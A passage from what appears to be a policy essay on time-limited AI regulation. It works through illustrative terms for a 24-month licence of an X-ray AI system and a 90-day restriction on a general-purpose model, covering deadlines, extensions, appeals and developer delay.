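Another option is to let some uses continue. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would carry out certain tasks, such as very large training runs, only with an unexpired digital licence. An authority could stop those tasks by refusing to renew the licence, but the chips could always allow a basic set of safe actions. Similarly, hospitals might keep using the X-ray system after its licence ended, but only as a second check on scans that a radiologist had already read. Someone would still have to decide which uses were safe, and hospitals might gradually go beyond them.

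A restriction can have an *outer limit*. If a review is unfinished when the restriction is first due to expire, the restriction continues, but only until a fixed final date. It then lapses, and the regulator must start again with new evidence. This prevents an indefinite ban, but it exposes the public to a dangerous model if testers don't finish in time.

Even with these remedies, lawmakers must choose whether to risk a rule ending too soon or lasting too long. The better default depends on how bad each error would be and whether anyone could undo it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, so a maximum duration is reasonable for rules on such models. Since a company cannot recall published weights, a ban on publishing them should not end automatically, though a regulator should have to reconsider it every year.

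### A 24-month licence

The terms below show how the features might fit together in the X-ray licence. They are an illustration, and nobody has tried this combination.

| Date | Term |
|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2027 | The developer starts its study and files a wind-down plan; the regulator hires independent evaluators |
| 1 March 2027 | The licence starts, for one named version in at most 40 hospitals |
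| 1 June 2028 (month 15) | The evaluators publish their review |
| 1 December 2028 (month 21) | The regulator's board holds a recorded vote to grant a full licence, extend this one once by up to six months, or let it end |
| 1 March 2029 (month 24) | The licence ends unless the board has voted otherwise |
| 1 June 2029 | The wind-down ends and hospitals switch the system off |

*The review is late.* If the evaluators have published nothing by 1 June 2028, no more hospitals may join. If the evaluators were slow, the board may extend the licence to 1 September 2029 and must publish its reasons. If the board does nothing, the developer can ask an appeal panel for the extension, so a regulator cannot end the licence by waiting. A developer that caused the delay by sending its data late cannot have the extension.

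Suppose the developer thinks the review proves the system safe, but the board considers the miss rate for one group of patients too high and votes to let the licence end. The developer has 14 days to appeal, and a three-member panel has 60 days to rule. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides alone. The ruling arrives by 13 February 2029, before the licence ends. The licence's end date does not move during the appeal, so the developer gains nothing by prolonging it.

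*A much stronger model appears midway.* In March 2028 the developer wants to rebuild its product on a new model. The licence covers only the named version, so the developer may test the new one on stored scans but not use it in patients' care. If the evaluators find the two versions equivalent, the earlier evidence carries over. Otherwise, the new version needs its own licence. Patients may have to wait for a better product.

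The old version might also disappear. A developer that relies on another company's model would need a contract to keep it available until the last possible wind-down date, 1 December 2029. All the notice periods Facchini found are shorter than a year, so the developer might have to run a model on its own servers.

### A 90-day restriction

Suppose a regulator is worried that a new general-purpose model could help attackers break into computer systems. It might restrict the model on these terms, which are also only an illustration:

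1. On 1 March 2027 the order names the model and bars the developer from offering it to the public through its servers. It also sets out the test results that would lift the restriction, and who decides whether the model has met them. Publishing the weights comes under a separate rule.
2. Independent testers report by 30 April (day 60). If the model meets the conditions, the restriction ends at once.
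3. Otherwise it ends on 30 May (day 90), unless the regulator's board votes to extend it once, by up to 60 days, and publishes its reasons.
4. It ends on 29 July (day 150) in any case. Any later order needs new evidence.

*The review is late.* The developer gains from delay because the restriction ends if nobody acts, so days on which it withholds access from the testers do not count. If it takes 20 days to provide access, day 90 moves from 30 May to 19 June, and the other deadlines move too. If the testers themselves are slow, the board can use its extension. If they have still not reported by the final date, the developer may release an untested model unless the regulator can show a court specific evidence of danger. A drafter who thought that risk too great would put the burden of proof on the developer instead, and accept that the restriction might last for years.

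*The parties disagree.* The developer says its safeguards passed the tests, but the board thinks the testers had too little time to find a way around them. An appeal panel has 21 days to decide, and the restriction stays in force until it does or until the final date, whichever comes first. The panel can apply definite, published conditions, which Anthropic did not have in June 2026.

Suppose a competitor releases a much stronger model on 15 April, day 45 of the 90-day restriction. The developer can then ask the panel to lift the restriction early, arguing that holding back its own model no longer protects anyone. Lifting it early could reward the competitor's haste, so the regulator may first seek an order against the stronger model, with separate evidence and its own 90 days. If the stronger model instead comes from the same developer, a new order must rest on dangerous abilities that the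 earlier model lacked. Otherwise the regulator could keep a series of models off the market with successive 90-day orders.
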